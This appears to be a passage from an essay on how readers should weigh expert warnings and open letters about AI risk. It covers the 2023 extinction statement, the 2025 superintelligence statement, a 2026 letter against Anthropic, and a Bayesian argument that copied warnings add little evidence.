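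Hinton's opinion of what a neural network might learn therefore deserves much more weight than his opinion of how governments would react to a near-disaster. The same distinction applies to LeCun's reassurances. Ballantyne suggests that experts can stay within their own field by making conditional claims. An AI scientist might say that if a company trains a system in a certain way and gives it certain powers, nobody will be able to correct it. Other experts could then judge whether any company would do so.

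### What people agree to when they sign

Organizers of open letters can collect hundreds of famous names under one short text. The shorter and vaguer the text, the less readers can learn from a signature about what the signer believes.

| Statement | What signers endorsed | What they could sign without believing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Extinction is likely |
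| October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | Superintelligence would cause extinction |
| November 2026 | Anthropic is not a safe AI company, and people must reject its attempt to amass power | Self-improving AI would escape human control |

The signers of the 2023 statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further in its headline, which said scientists had warned of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent might sign the statement but object to the headline.

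The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* helps readers judge the names by labelling each signer as an AI scientist or as another notable figure. Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award, computing's top prize, in 2007, is in the second group. The organizers evidently recognized that the prize doesn't make its winner an expert on AI. The signers also included philosophers, economists and political scientists, which is reasonable for a question that no single field can answer.

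The 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to build. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), none of the three companies' leaders signed it, but six staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI did, as did the head of the Chinese company Z.ai. A signature is better evidence of sincerity when the signer risks something by signing, so these few signatures may be stronger evidence than those of the executives who signed in 2023.

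The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* began with more than 700 names, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. It later had 71,390, of which 5,000 came from another group's petition. The hundredfold increase is some evidence of public support, one of the statement's two conditions, but hardly any evidence of scientific consensus, the other. The institute checks signers' email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names on its open letters. These checks establish that people signed, but not whether they know anything about AI.

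The number of signatures on a letter also depends on whether the organizers count companies or people. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes two letters from July 2026. In one, 235 companies defended open-weight models. In the other, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amazon adds as much to the first count as a single engineer adds to the second. OpenAI later signed the first letter, and its chief scientist signed the second.

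The relevance of a famous name also depends on the claim. More than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed another letter that month, *We Must Act Now*, which warned about AI's economic effects, according to the law firm CMS (2026). An economist's Nobel Prize is a good reason to take that letter seriously, but it would add little to a warning about losing control of AI.

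### An unlikely coalition

Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reports that the statement against Anthropic appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares were due to start trading, and that about 430 people had signed it by the following evening. The names on *The MisAnthropic Statement* include the safety researcher Nate Soares; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Gary Marcus and Thomas Dietterich, both critics of alarming claims about AI. The list published on the first day did not include Hinton, Bengio or LeCun. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes the organizer, Dan Hendrycks, as saying the signers "disagree on almost everything".

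The signers could agree on this text because it attributes to Anthropic the warning that self-improving AI could escape human control, then accuses the company of racing to build such AI first. A signer who thinks the warning is nonsense can still accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Yet Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) opens with a claim about what "experts agree" the pursuit of self-improving AI will do. Some of the signers probably disagree with one another about the technology, even though they agreed to criticize the company.

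Three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, also signed. Proving theorems does little to prepare someone to judge a company's safety policy, but some of the charges take little expertise to check. Anyone can compare Anthropic's present safety pledges with its earlier ones, and its request to weaken SB 1047 is on record. On those points, the medals add publicity but no evidence. Some signers also have possible conflicts of interest, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI.

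### Ten warnings, or one warning ten times

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 99. Each expert is twice as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it isn't, so one warning doubles the odds to 2 to 99. If ten experts reach their opinions independently, their warnings double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 99, and the listener should put the chance at 91 percent. But if nine of the ten are only repeating the first, the odds double once and the chance is about 2 percent.

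Goldman proves more generally that a follower can add no evidence even without copying the leader every time. Someone who adopts the leader's opinion 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, adds nothing if they are just as likely to do so when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. The follower's agreement counts as extra evidence only if they have some chance of catching the leader's mistakes.

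Most experts probably fall somewhere between independence and copying. If each of the other nine is 1.1 times as likely to join in when the first expert is right as when the first is wrong, all ten together multiply the odds by about 4.7 (2 × 1.1⁹), which raises the chance from 1 percent to about 4.5 percent. Even a little checking helps, but far less than ten separate investigations would.

An expert's decision not to warn, after considering the question, is also evidence. Suppose each expert warns 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. Each warning then doubles the odds that the danger is real, and each decision not to warn multiplies them by 40/70. If ten experts independently warn and ten independently decide not to, the odds rise by a factor of only 3.8, but an open letter lists only the people who signed, so its readers don't see how many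 decided not to warn.

Nobody can tell from the missing names who refused to sign, because most people were never asked, were too busy or dislike open letters. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported that LeCun had not signed the 2023 statement when it appeared. His public arguments show that he disagreed with the statement, but few other scientists who didn't sign have explained themselves so clearly.

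The organizers of the 2023 and 2025 statements wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts are worried. This can encourage people who had feared they were alone in worrying, but it also makes later signatures less independent, because those signers know who has already signed. A law professor who signs after reading Hinton probably relies on him for the technical part of the argument. The signature of an engineer who has tested whether models deceive their operators adds more, because the tests could have shown that they don't. Likewise, ten commentators who repeat LeCun's reassurances should count as little more than LeCun alone.

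### Whether prestige changes minds

To measure the effect of prestige, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same warning under different names. One group might read it as Hinton's, another as an unknown computer scientist's, and another with no name. A version credited to a Nobel laureate in medicine would show whether readers discount famous people who speak outside their field. Researchers would have to test a denial by LeCun in the same way.

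Existing studies of opinion about AI are relevant to what a famous name adds to a warning or a denial, but they don't answer the question. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines but not the speaker. In the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, the newcomers who became more worried may have been deferring to the speaker or hearing a good argument for the first time.

Two Turing Award winners took opposite sides in the Munk Debate, so their prestige may have cancelled out, or it may never have mattered much. Kenneth Pollack's influence before the Iraq War suggests that listeners also care which side an expert seems to come from.

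### Getting a hearing

A famous name can draw attention to evidence even if it adds none. If a Nobel laureate in physics had raised David Albright's objections to the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes, editors might have put them on the front page instead of page A18, and members of Congress would have been more likely to see them before voting.

Timothy Caulfield and Declan Fahy defend this use of fame in *Science, Celebrities, and Public Engagement*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They think that celebrities are unlikely to lose their influence and that scientists should use celebrity culture to engage citizens. Otherwise, actors and wellness gurus will keep most of the audience. Fame and seniority can also protect a critic. Hinton, an emeritus professor with a Nobel Prize, has much less to fear from an AI company than the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed.

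These benefits don't depend on the famous person being right. Pauling's reputation helped him campaign against nuclear weapons and later promote vitamin C. Attention is also limited, so a reporter who calls Hinton about a new hacking test may not call the engineer who ran it.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows how quickly prominent signers can get a politician's attention. Its signers included senior executives as well as ordinary staff, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A week after the letter appeared, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and cited its more than 1,300 signatures (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). His stated reason was the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI." The signers had mainly asked for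 help developing tools to pace AI, which a person could support without wanting mandatory rules.
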